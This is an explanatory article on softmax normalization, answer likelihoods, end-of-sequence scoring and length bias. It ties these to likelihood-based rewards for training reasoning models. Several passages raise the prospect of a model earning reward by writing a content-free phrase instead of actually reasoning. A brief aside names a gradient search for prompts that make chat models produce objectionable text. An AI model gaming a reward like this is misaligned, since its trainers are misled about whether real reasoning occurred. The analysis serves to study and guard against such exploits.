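# Why one context cannot raise a language model's likelihood of every possible answer

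## How a language model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each way the text could continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to produce replies, choosing a continuation of the conversation one small piece at a time. We can also use these probabilities to compute how likely the model was to give an exact answer to a question, even if the model did not write that answer.

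The text before an answer affects the probability the model assigns to it. A hint or a worked example can make the right answer far more likely, and a misleading remark can make it less likely. No text can make every possible output more likely at once, because the probabilities always add up to one and some outputs must lose what others gain. But text could make every answer on a list picked out for comparison more likely, since the list omits most of what the model could output.

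### From text to probabilities

Language models operate on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, often at points other than word boundaries. For example, the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t" (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026, *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*). A model's vocabulary is the list of all tokens it can output. Older vocabularies had about 32,000 entries, and today's are much larger. The model can also output a special end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the output.

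At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could output next. A logit can take any value, positive or negative. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, then multiplies that list by a large matrix with one row per token. Each row yields one logit.

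A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If there are n possible tokens with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum of all the terms makes the probabilities add up to one, a requirement called normalization. A single token can have nearly all of the probability. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-2 receives the input "In the kingdom of the blind, the" and assigns the token "one" a probability of 0.98. All the other tokens share the remaining 0.02.

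A text cannot make every token more likely by raising all the logits together. Adding a constant k to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(k), and this factor cancels because it appears in the numerator and in each term of the denominator. The table shows this for a toy vocabulary of three tokens whose logits start at 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Probability at the start | All logits raised by 3 | Logits raised by 3, 1 and 1 |
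|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.936 |
| "6" | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.047 |
| "five" | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.017 |

In the last column every logit has gone up, yet two of the three probabilities have gone down. This happens because a token's log-probability is its logit minus log Z, where Z is the sum in the denominator of the softmax formula. In the last column log Z rises by 2.66. The first token's logit rises by 3, so its probability grows, but the other two logits rise by only 1, so their probabilities shrink. To tell whether added text has made a token more likely, one therefore has to know how all the logits changed, not just the token's own.

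The cancellation has long been known. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that a model's probabilities determine its logits only up to a constant, which may vary with the input text. *AutoTool* (2025) gives a line-by-line proof and includes the converse, that two sets of logits giving the same probabilities differ by a common constant. Kadav and colleagues used this fact to compress models. They shifted all the logits of several real models by making the same change to every row of the final matrix. The KL divergence between the old and new probabilities (a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical) was about one billionth or less.

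That experiment needed a correction for Gemma 4, a Google model that passes its logits through a squashing function before the softmax. Adding the same amount to every logit before that function changes them by different amounts afterward. This still cannot raise every token's probability at once, because the softmax comes last and makes the probabilities sum to 1.

*Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) shows that the standard training loss also stays exactly the same when all logits shift by the same amount, so nothing in that loss stops their overall level from drifting. Very large logits cause rounding errors, so some developers add a penalty, the z-loss, that grows as log Z moves away from a target. Google did this for its PaLM model. The overall level that the z-loss controls has no effect on the model's predictions.

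### Answers of several tokens

Most answers are longer than one token. To get the probability of a whole answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the question and all the earlier answer tokens as input. For a question x and an answer y made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, this chain rule reads

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) × p(end | x, y₁, …, yₘ)

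The vertical bar means "given". The last factor is the probability that the model outputs the end-of-sequence token after the answer's last token. A complete answer is an answer scored together with that end-of-sequence token. Vieira and colleagues point out that in modern language models, the probability of a string is defined as this product of the single-token probabilities the network computes.

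Suppose a model is asked "What is six times seven?" and its tokenizer splits numbers into digits. The complete answer "42" has three tokens: "4", "2" and the end-of-sequence token. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "2" a probability of 0.8 after "4", and the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.9 after "42", the complete answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the model answered the question many times, drawing each token at random according to its probability, about 36% of the replies would be exactly "42".

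The remaining 0.64 is divided among all other outputs. Those that don't start with "4" have a total probability of 0.5, those that start with "4" but don't continue with "2" have 0.1, and those that start with "42" and continue, such as "420" or "42, of course", have 0.04. Without the end-of-sequence factor, the score would have been 0.40, which is the total probability of "42" and all its extensions.

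The product of many probabilities can be tiny even when each one is high. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in ten billion. Researchers therefore usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Natural logarithms give log-probabilities in units called nats. The three tokens of "42" have log-probabilities of −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11 nats, for a total of −1.02. The total for the 200-token answer is −21.1. A log-probability is never above zero, and it is exactly zero only when the model assigns a probability of 1.

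A language model assigns these probabilities to strings of tokens, not to meanings. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions the fraction 8/5, which equals 1.6. An examiner would accept either form, but a language model gives each its own probability, and raising one may well lower the other.

### Scoring an answer without generating it

When a model generates text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks the end-of-sequence token. To score a fixed answer, the program instead runs the model on the question followed by the answer, and looks up the probability the model gave each answer token based on the text before it. This is called teacher forcing. In the example, the model computes its probabilities for the second token as if it had already output "4", even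 if generation would have produced "6".

The scored answer is often a reference answer, the one a dataset stores as correct for the question. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) let a model write its reasoning and an answer, replace that answer with the reference answer, and feed the edited text back to the model to get the token probabilities. *GeneralThinker* (2026) does the same with answers inside a box command, and adds up the log-probabilities of the reference answer's tokens.

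Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) note in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that scoring a reference answer takes a single pass of the model over it, without sampling any answers. Estimating the probability by sampling is impractical for long answers. The model would have to generate more than a billion replies, on average, before the 200-token answer above appeared once.

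### Context, baseline and gain

An answer's context is all the text that comes before it, which always includes the question x. The additional text being studied is c, such as an instruction, a few worked examples, or reasoning the model has written itself. The model gives answer y a baseline probability of p(y | x) without c, and a probability of p(y | c, x) with it.

The gain of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

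gain(y) = log p(y | c, x) − log p(y | x)

A gain of 0.69 nats means the context makes the answer twice as likely, and a gain of −0.69 means half as likely. A gain of zero means the context makes no difference. An answer's gain is the sum of the gains of its tokens, as in the "42" example with a helpful context.

| Token | Baseline probability | Probability with c | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
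| "4" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| "2" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| End-of-sequence token | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Complete answer | 0.36 | 0.684 | 0.64 |

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) trains models on nearly this quantity. The model writes a short thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary document, and the reward is the token's log-probability with the thought minus its log-probability without it. The researchers compute the second log-probability with a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the model, partly to make the reward harder to exploit. The difference therefore reflects some recent training as well as the thought, whereas a gain in the strict sense compares two contexts under the same model.

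Some methods do not subtract a baseline. *GeneralThinker*, for example, uses the raw log-probability of the reference answer. When the question, answer and model are fixed, the baseline is the same for every context, so leaving it out does not change which context scores best. It does matter when comparing different answers, since an answer can score well just because it was already likely without the context.

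A context is content-free if it carries no information about the particular question or its answer. "After careful thought, the final answer is:" would be an example, because the same words could precede the answer to any question. The term comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), which replaced the text to be judged with content-free inputs, such as "N/A" or the empty string, to measure a model's built-in preference for certain labels. When "N/A" replaced the text in a task with the labels "positive" and "negative", OpenAI's GPT-3 still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Here, the content-free text is added to the question instead of replacing it.

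Whether a string is free of content can depend on the task. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a model that had to judge whether one text follows from another. When "N/A" replaced both texts, the model leaned towards "yes", probably because "N/A" does follow from "N/A". It is therefore safer to measure how filler text affects the answers than to assume it has no effect.

The possibility that one text could favour every answer became a practical concern with a recent way of training models to reason. Usually, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program compares the answer with a reference answer, and correct outputs earn a reward that makes similar outputs more likely. Zhou and colleagues observe that simple checking rules work in mathematics and programming but are hard to write for fields such as law, chemistry or economics. Their method, VeriFree, drops the check and rewards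 the reasoning according to how probable it makes the reference answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), lists about ten methods that base their reward on a reference answer, most of them using its likelihood in some form. In all the likelihood-based methods, the model's own reasoning is the context c, and training makes the model more likely to write whatever text raises the score. If some fixed text raised the likelihood of every answer, a model could earn reward on every question by writing that text instead of reasoning.

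## Why a gain for some answers must be paid for by others

The argument that no context can raise the likelihood of every answer to a question has three premises, and each can fail depending on how researchers score answers.

One premise is that the answers exclude one another. Each run of the model produces a single output, so a run that outputs "42" and then the end-of-sequence token has not also produced "43" or "42, of course". The probability of getting any one of several complete answers is therefore the sum of their probabilities. Without the end-of-sequence token, this sum can count some outputs twice, because the probability of "4" includes outputs that continue to "42".

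The probabilities of all possible answers must also add up to 1, which requires counting any output as an answer, including refusals, empty replies and nonsense. Before the model outputs anything, the total probability is 1. At each step, softmax divides the probability of the text so far among the possible next tokens, so none is lost. In the example of six times seven, the 0.36 for "42" and the 0.64 for all other outputs add up to 1.

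In principle, a model could keep going forever without outputting the end-of-sequence token, so endless outputs have to count as one more outcome. Without this outcome, the argument would fail, because a context that only made the model more likely to stop could raise the likelihood of every finite answer. In practice, programs cut off the output at a maximum length, and the cut-off outputs count as this outcome.

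Finally, the score has to be the answer's probability, or something that always rises and falls with it, such as its logarithm. Some methods use other scores, like the average probability of the answer's tokens, which need not add up to one across all possible answers.

### The proof

Given the premises, the proof takes one line. Add up the change in probability over every possible output y:

Σ [p(y | c, x) − p(y | x)] = 1 − 1 = 0

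Because the changes in probability sum to zero, a context that raises the probability of one answer must lower the probability of at least one other, and the total increase must equal the total decrease.

The proof assumes only that the model's probabilities are normalized, so it applies to models of any size, before or after training, and to contexts of any length, including nonsensical ones. It does not show which outputs become less likely, or how many. In the earlier example, a helpful context raised the probability of "42" from 0.36 to 0.684, so the total probability of all other outputs fell from 0.64 to 0.316, but some of them may have become more likely individually.

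Although a context cannot make every possible output more likely, it can do so for all but one. If it lowers one token's logit and leaves the others unchanged, the softmax denominator shrinks, and the probability that token loses goes to the other tokens, which all become more likely by the same factor.

Increases and decreases in the answers' likelihoods cancel when measured in probability but not in nats, because a change in nats is relative to each answer's own baseline. In the "42" example, the right answer gains 0.64 nats, while the other outputs as a group lose 0.71.

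### A case where both answers rise

Suppose a model often starts a new line before it answers a yes-or-no question. Someone then adds an instruction to answer on the same line. The table gives example probabilities for the next token.

| Next token | Baseline | With the instruction | Change | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.51 |
| "No" | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 | 0.56 |
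| Newline | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −2.08 |
| All other tokens | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" both rise, and all of the increase comes from the newline. Someone who looked only at "Yes" and "No" would see each gain about half a nat and would miss the newline's loss.

Neither gain is evidence that the instruction helped the model choose between the answers. The instruction raised the probability of "Yes" by two thirds and that of "No" by three quarters, so "Yes" went from 1.5 times as likely as "No" at baseline to 1.43 times as likely. If "Yes" is correct, the instruction shifted the model slightly towards the wrong answer, even though it made the correct one much more likely.

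"Yes" and "No" can both become more likely here only because half of the baseline probability was on other responses. If the model could answer only "Yes" or "No", their probabilities would add up to one, and any gain for one would be a loss for the other.

### How much a whole list of answers can gain

The amount of probability elsewhere sets a limit on how far a list of answers can rise together. Let A be the answer set, meaning the list of answers under comparison, and let m be the sum of their baseline probabilities, which is the baseline mass on the answer set. Suppose a context multiplies the probability of every answer in A by at least k. Their total probability with the context is then at least k × m. Since no total can exceed one,

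k × m ≤ 1, and therefore k ≤ 1/m

No context can multiply the likelihood of every answer in the set by more than 1/m, so the smallest gain in the set is at most log(1/m) nats.

| Baseline mass on the answer set | Largest factor all the answers can share | Same limit in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 3.9 |
| One in a billion | One billion | 20.7 |

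The top row is the original result. When the answer set contains every output with any probability, the answers cannot all become more likely. The bottom rows show how quickly this restriction loosens as the set's baseline probability falls. If the listed answers hold only 2% of the probability at baseline, a context could in theory make every one of them 50 times as likely by taking all the probability from every other output. A real model can only come close to this, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

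One answer can rise by a factor of more than 1/m only if another answer in the set rises by a smaller factor than 1/m. Take two answers with a baseline probability of 0.01 each, so that m is 0.02 and 1/m is 50. A context could raise one of them to 0.90, a factor of 90. The other could then rise to at most 0.10, a factor of 10.

If we also know M, the mass on the answer set with the context, the limit tightens from 1/m to M/m, because M replaces 1 in the proof. M/m is also the average of the answers' factors, weighted by their baseline probabilities. In the yes-or-no example, the mass rises from 0.50 to 0.85, so M/m is 1.7. "Yes" rose by a factor of 1.67, just below this average, and "No" by 1.75, just above it.

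Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) measured this mass in real models in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They studied multiple-choice questions, where a program usually picks the listed choice with the highest probability, and looked at the probability that the model gives to other wordings, such as "bathtub" when the listed choice is "whirlpool bath". They define the mass on the answer choices as the sum of the choices' probabilities and show that it is at most one if no choice is the beginning of another.

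In the paper's example, the question is what a person who wants to be submerged in water should use. The model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, leaving 0.10 for everything else. Even if that 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would raise "puddle" only to 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath". A context could add at most 0.10 to the two choices combined, so it could not raise both by more than about 11%.

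Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three datasets. Listing the answer choices in the prompt substantially raised the total probability the models gave those choices, and worked examples raised it too. But listing the choices substantially lowered accuracy for two of the models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie. As in the yes-or-no example, a model can give the listed choices more total probability and still choose worse among them.

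The limit matters least for long answers because their baseline probabilities are small. The earlier 200-token answer could gain up to 21.1 nats on its own. A context that raised each token's probability from 0.9 to 0.95 would add 10.8 nats, making the whole answer about 50,000 times as likely. Thousands of such answers could each gain that much at once without coming near the limit.

### A context for each answer, or one context for every answer

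It is easy to confuse the impossible claim with another that is largely true. The two differ only in the order of "each" and "some":

- For each answer, some context raises it.
- Some context raises each answer.

Choosing a context after seeing the answer is different from choosing one context in advance that has to work for every answer. Suppose a model can output only "Yes" or "No". The hint "The answer is yes" would probably raise the likelihood of "Yes", and "The answer is no" would probably raise that of "No", so each answer has a context that raises it. But no single hint can raise both, even one that combines these two.

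Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested a strong form of the first claim on the models of the time. They took excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia text, and chose a target token for each. Then they searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens to place before the excerpt so that the target became the model's most likely next token. They called the target reachable if they found such a prompt.

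For prompts of up to three tokens, the search built the prompt backwards from the excerpt. At each step it tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one that made the target most likely. For longer prompts it used greedy coordinate gradient, a method known for finding prompts that make chat models produce objectionable text. It starts with random tokens and repeatedly swaps one for another that the model's gradients suggest will make the target more likely. On a model with seven billion parameters, each such search took about two minutes.

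When the target was the token that actually came next in Wikitext, the search succeeded for 97.16% of targets with Falcon-7b, 98.64% with Llama-7b and 97.00% with Falcon-40b. When the targets were the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability after an excerpt, the search succeeded for 89% with Falcon-7b and between 85% and 86% with the other two models. For targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, tested only with Falcon-7b, success fell to 46%. Even so, prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

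These figures probably understate how often some context raises a given token's likelihood. The test required the target to overtake every other token, and a token can become a thousand times more likely without doing that. A failed search also means only that this method found no working prompt of ten tokens or fewer, and one may still exist. But there is a limit on what a prompt can do within a single attention layer, where the network combines information from different tokens. Bhargava and colleagues prove that a prompt of a given length can shift the layer's output by only a limited amount. Their bound assumes a cap on the size of the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and it loosens as the prompt gets longer.

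None of this supports the second claim. Only one token can be the most likely for a given prompt, barring ties, so a prompt that succeeded for one of an excerpt's 75 targets failed for the other 74, and each target needed its own prompt.

Later work on the first claim includes *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025), which proves that for a common transformer design, every possible output has some input that produces it. But these inputs are arbitrary vectors, which need not correspond to any tokens a user could type.

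*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calls a model controllable on a set of outcomes only if a user can reach every outcome in the set from every starting prompt, not just one. The outcomes are properties of the output, such as its length or formality, rather than exact strings. In the paper's experiments, language and image models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and the results depended heavily on the model and the task.

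This finding conflicts less with the 97% figure than it seems to, because the two studies look for prompts differently. Cheng and colleagues draw inputs at random and ignore outcomes that come up too rarely, while Bhargava and colleagues search for the best input they can find. A very rare prompt that produces the outcome would therefore count in Bhargava's study but not in Cheng's. In any case, normalization does not explain the failures, because controllability lets the user choose different inputs for each outcome and each starting prompt, so it is still a claim of the first kind.

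### One context for many questions

Normalization prevents a context from raising the likelihood of every possible answer to a single question. But a dataset has many questions, each with its own reference answer. Normalization allows one context to raise the likelihood of all these reference answers, because the probabilities add up to one separately for each question.

Suppose a dataset has two questions, "What is six times seven?" and "What is the capital of France?" Adding "After careful thought, the final answer is:" raises the probability of "42" from 0.36 to 0.60 for the first question and of "Paris" from 0.50 to 0.75 for the second. Other outputs lose a total of 0.24 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, so none of the gain for "42" comes from "Paris". The same text could raise the probability of the reference answer to each of a million questions, provided that other outputs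 for each question became less likely.

The outputs that become less likely can be anything the model could have produced instead of the reference answer. If they are wrong answers, the context has helped. But they may also be blank lines, polite introductions, or correct answers in different words. We cannot tell which from the rise in the reference answer's likelihood alone.

This is why the limit does little to directly protect training methods that score a model by the likelihood of reference answers. No text can raise the likelihood of every answer to a question, but a higher score only requires a text that raises the likelihood of one answer, the reference, to each of many questions. A fixed phrase can do that without any information about the questions, as long as the reference answers have something in common that other outputs lack.

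If a reference answer has a baseline probability of p, its log-probability can still rise by at most −log p, since its probability cannot exceed one. The average gain over a dataset therefore cannot exceed the average of −log p over its reference answers. For two answers with baselines of 0.36 and 0.02, the largest possible gains are 1.02 and 3.91 nats, for an average of 2.47. A phrase can reach this limit only by making every reference answer certain. A phrase that is the same for every question cannot identify the answers by itself, so reaching the limit would depend on what the model has already learned.

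Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions and puts all its probability on "Yes" and "No". A phrase that makes the model more likely to say "Yes" raises the probability of the reference answer where that answer is "Yes" and lowers it where it is "No". To raise it on every question, a context has to push the model toward "Yes" on some questions and "No" on others, so a gain on all of them shows that the context favors the reference answers. But if the model also puts probability on newlines, as in the table above, a context can raise the probability of both answers to every question, and the reference answer gains whichever one it is.

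The original limit also comes back if a dataset contains the same question twice with different reference answers. The probabilities of the two answers can't add up to more than 1, so the 1/m bound applies to them. With baselines of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, no context could make both answers more than 1.25 times as likely.

### The same limit in data compression

Data compression has the same limit, with file sizes in place of probabilities. A lossless compressor turns each file into a string of bits from which a program can recover the file exactly. Suppose no compressed string is an opening of another, so that the program always knows where one ends. If ℓ(y) is the compressed length of file y in bits, then Kraft's inequality, which Leon Kraft published in 1949, states that

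Σ 2^(−ℓ(y)) ≤ 1

The reason is much the same as for answers. If you choose each bit by flipping a fair coin, the chance of producing a given string of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). No sequence of flips can begin with two of the compressed strings, so their chances add up to at most one. Shortening a file's compressed form by one bit doubles its term in the sum, just as a gain of 0.69 nats doubles an answer's probability.

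So no compressor can shorten every file. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits. Each contributes 2^(−n) if left uncompressed, so together they use up the total of one. A compressor that shortened all of them would push the sum above one. Even without the rule about openings, fewer than one in 512 of these files can shrink by ten bits or more, because there are too few strings that short.

Yet compressors can shorten nearly all files of one kind, especially with a preset dictionary, a file of typical content that the compressing and decompressing programs both load beforehand. According to a guide on Mintlify, a documentation platform, the compression program Zstandard can build such a dictionary from a set of samples. In one example, the dictionary greatly improves the compression of about 10,000 records of GitHub users, each about 1 KB long. It helps most in the first few kilobytes of a file, where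 the compressor still has too little of the file's own content to work from.

HTTP Toolkit gives a smaller example, a short status message from a server. Zstandard compresses it to 65 bytes on its own, and to 28 bytes with an earlier message as the dictionary. The two messages have the same layout and field names and differ only in the server's number and status. The saving of 37 bytes, or 296 bits, corresponds to a gain of about 205 nats. A string of 28 bytes can take 2²²⁴ different values, which is enough to give every message such a server will ever send an equally short form.

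The dictionary acts as a content-free context. It contains what messages of one kind have in common and nothing specific to the next message. It can shorten all messages of that kind, but only those. The guide on Mintlify notes that no universal dictionary exists and recommends a separate one for each type of data.

The parallel is imperfect because Kraft's inequality allows the sum to be less than one. For example, Zstandard files normally begin with the same four bytes, so the compressor never uses the vast majority of possible strings. Removing those bytes would make every compressed file shorter. A language model has no unused probability to hand out in this way, because softmax always makes the probabilities sum to exactly one.

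## When one answer is the opening of another: length and the end-of-sequence token

The proof that no context can raise the likelihood of every answer assumes that the answers are mutually exclusive. If the scores for "4" and "42" leave out the end-of-sequence token, these answers are not mutually exclusive, because each score is then the probability that the output starts with that string.

In the earlier example, "4" scores 0.50 as an opening and "42" scores 0.40. The scores sum to 0.90, but the chance that an output starts with either one is 0.50, because every output that starts with "42" also starts with "4" and is counted in both scores. Suppose a context raises the probability of "4" to 0.90 and leaves the probability of "2" after "4" at 0.80. The scores rise to 0.90 and 0.72, which sum to 1.62. The sum can exceed 1 because the two outcomes are not mutually exclusive.

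### Openings and complete answers

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, define the probability of an opening as the sum of the probabilities of all complete strings that begin with it. The probability of the end-of-sequence token is then a ratio:

p(end | x, y) = p(y as a complete answer | x) / p(y as an opening | x)

For "42" this is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9, the chance that an output starting with "42" is exactly "42". The gain of a complete answer is therefore the gain of its opening plus the gain of the end-of-sequence token.

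A complete answer ends with the end-of-sequence token, which cannot appear earlier, so no complete answer is the opening of another. Two openings are mutually exclusive only if neither begins with the other.

### The condition under which openings exclude one another

Wiegreffe and colleagues state the condition as a proposition. For any context x and any set S of strings in which no string is an opening of another,

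Σ p(y | x) ≤ 1, summing over the strings y in S

To prove it, let k be the number of tokens in the longest string in S, and replace each shorter string with all of its k-token extensions. This leaves the total probability unchanged. For example, if "4" has a probability of 0.5, the two-token strings that start with "4" have a total probability of 0.5, because the probabilities of the next token add up to one.

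No two strings in S can share an extension, because it would begin with both of them, and the shorter would then be an opening of the longer. So the extended strings are all different, and each has k tokens. The probabilities of all possible strings of k tokens add up to one, so those of the extended strings add up to at most one.

Some outputs end before k tokens, so the proof needs a rule for what follows the end-of-sequence token. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, describes the usual rule, in which a padding token fills every remaining position with probability 1. Padding an output therefore never changes its probability.

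Wiegreffe and colleagues also give a proof that merges strings instead of extending them. Take the answers "42", "43" and "7". The first two both start with "4" and then differ, so their combined probability is at most that of "4". Replacing them with "4" leaves "4" and "7", which are different first tokens, so their total probability is at most one. Longer lists may need more rounds of merging, but each round shortens the list, so the process always ends.

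Real multiple-choice tests sometimes break the condition. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that one choice was the opening of another in 24 of 1,140 questions from MMLU (a test covering many academic subjects), 5 of 500 from CommonsenseQA, and none of 500 from OpenbookQA. The MMLU figure is an upper limit because many of these choices are numbers. "2" is an opening of "200" if the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, but not if "200" is a single token.

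### A context that raises every opening

The scores of openings of different lengths, like "4" and "42", can rise together because some of the same outputs count toward both. But a context can also raise the score of every opening of a given length, even though those openings exclude one another, and a single context can do this for all lengths at once.

Suppose a model can output only the symbols "a" and "b" and the end-of-sequence token. At baseline, each step has a 0.5 probability of stopping and a 0.25 probability of producing each symbol. A context lowers the stopping probability to 0.1 and raises the probability of each symbol to 0.45. The probability of any given opening of n symbols then rises from 0.25ⁿ to 0.45ⁿ, whichever symbols it contains.

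| Symbols | Each opening, baseline | Each opening, with context | Each complete answer, baseline | Each complete answer, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.203 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 0.0911 | 0.0078 | 0.0091 |
| 4 | 0.0039 | 0.0410 | 0.0020 | 0.0041 |

This context makes every opening more likely except the empty one, which begins every output. If researchers score answers without the end-of-sequence token, the context raises the score of every non-empty answer the model could give.

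There are 2ⁿ openings of n symbols, so their probabilities add up to 2ⁿ × 0.25ⁿ = 0.5ⁿ at baseline and to 0.9ⁿ with the context. In any language model, the probabilities of all openings of length n add up to the probability that the output has at least n tokens. Adding these totals over all lengths from 1 upward gives the average output length, so the probabilities of all non-empty openings add up to that average instead of to one. A context that makes outputs longer increases this sum, which goes from 1 to 9 in this example.

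This is consistent with the proposition, because the probabilities of all openings of any one length still add up to at most one. The probability they gain comes from outputs that would have ended before reaching that length. The chance that an output ends before reaching three symbols, for example, falls from 0.875 to 0.271.

The 1/m limit from the previous section therefore applies to each length separately, with m equal to the baseline probability of reaching that length. For three symbols, m is 0.125, so no context can make every three-symbol opening more than 8 times as likely. In the example, they become 5.8 times as likely. If a model already writes at least ten tokens 99% of the time, no context can make every ten-token opening more than about 1% more likely. The exception matters most when the model would often have stopped before reaching the length of the answer being scored.

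The toy model's result does not depend on its having two symbols. In any model, a context that lowers only the end-of-sequence token's logit at every step makes every other token more likely, and so raises the probability of every non-empty opening.

### What scoring the end-of-sequence token changes

The last two columns of the table show the same limit. The empty answer and the answers of one or two symbols become less likely, while longer answers become more likely. Together, the short answers lose 0.604 in probability, and the long answers gain exactly that amount.

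A complete answer of n symbols gains 0.59n − 1.61 nats. Each symbol adds 0.59 nats because its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and the end-of-sequence token subtracts 1.61 because its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1. That token occurs only once, however long the answer is, so the total is positive for answers of three or more symbols. An answer of 100 symbols gains about 57 nats.

When the end-of-sequence token is included, no context can raise the likelihood of every possible answer, but a context can still raise the likelihood of every answer on a list of long ones. If all the reference answers in a dataset have three or more symbols, this context makes each of them more likely, even though it carries no information about which symbols are correct. An instruction to be brief could do the same for a dataset of short answers by making the model more likely to stop after a word or two.

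### Length bias in machine translation

Machine translation researchers ran into a related problem years before likelihood-based rewards. Their systems searched for the translation with the highest total log-probability and often returned one that was too short. The systems used beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step. Keeping more candidates made the results worse, even though it should have helped find better translations.

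Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, explain this with the idea of a budget. In one of their examples, the empty translation, which is just the end-of-sequence token, has a log-probability of −10.1. Each word of a longer translation adds a negative number to its total log-probability, which has to stay above −10.1 to beat the empty translation. The correct translation, a sentence about British rowers winning Olympic gold, used up this budget by the third step.

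A narrow search happens to avoid the problem. In the rowing example, the empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, so a search that keeps ten candidates drops it immediately, but one that keeps 1,000 does not. When Murray and Chiang widened the search from 10 to 1,000 candidates in a Russian–English system, average output length fell from 90% to 31% of the correct length, and 37.3% of the translations were empty. The system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 24.9 to 3.7.

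Adding a fixed bonus for each word gave the best results overall, though dividing the score by the length worked nearly as well. With the bonus, the 1,000-candidate search scored 25.7 on BLEU, and its translations were about the right length. The bonus acts on scores much like the context in the two-symbol example, which adds 0.59 nats per symbol. But the bonus changes the scores directly, so they are no longer the logarithms of normalized probabilities.

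The same bias appears in newer work on training rewards. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) considers a model trained to maximize the sum of the log-probabilities that another model gives to its output. Log-probabilities are never positive, so no token can increase this sum. When the end-of-sequence token is the most likely next token, stopping at once gives a higher total than writing anything else first. To fix this, the paper subtracts a reference model's log-probabilities, so an extra token can raise the score as well as lower it.

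Subtracting a baseline to compute gain removes the automatic penalty for length, but the score can still favor some lengths over others. In the two-symbol example, the longest answers have the lowest log-probabilities but the largest gains. A given reference answer has a fixed length, so its score can't be raised by shortening it, but it can still be raised by text that makes the model more likely to write an answer of about that length.

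### How easily contexts change when a model stops

Users often ask for a short or long reply. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such instructions control output length effectively without changing the model, and traces much of this control to the attention mechanism in the model's lower layers.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear predictors to estimate an output's length from the internal states of models with seven to eight billion parameters. On the natural-language datasets, the predictors' errors were 57% to 88% as large as those of a statistical baseline. When the model wrote "Wait", typically to reconsider its reasoning, the predicted length jumped by more than 70 tokens on average. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's internal state along the direction the predictor had found made its answers to school mathematics problems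 longer, and shifting it the opposite way made them shorter. A context that shifted the state in the same way would change the chance of stopping at many steps, as in the two-symbol example.

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) studies attacks in which a company that serves a model inflates the number of output tokens, which customers pay for. It measures the average probability of the end-of-sequence token, which the attacks reduced sharply, though stronger attacks reduced it little further. Part of that drop is an effect of length. A response stops only once, so the stopping probability averaged over all its steps tends to be lower when the response is longer.

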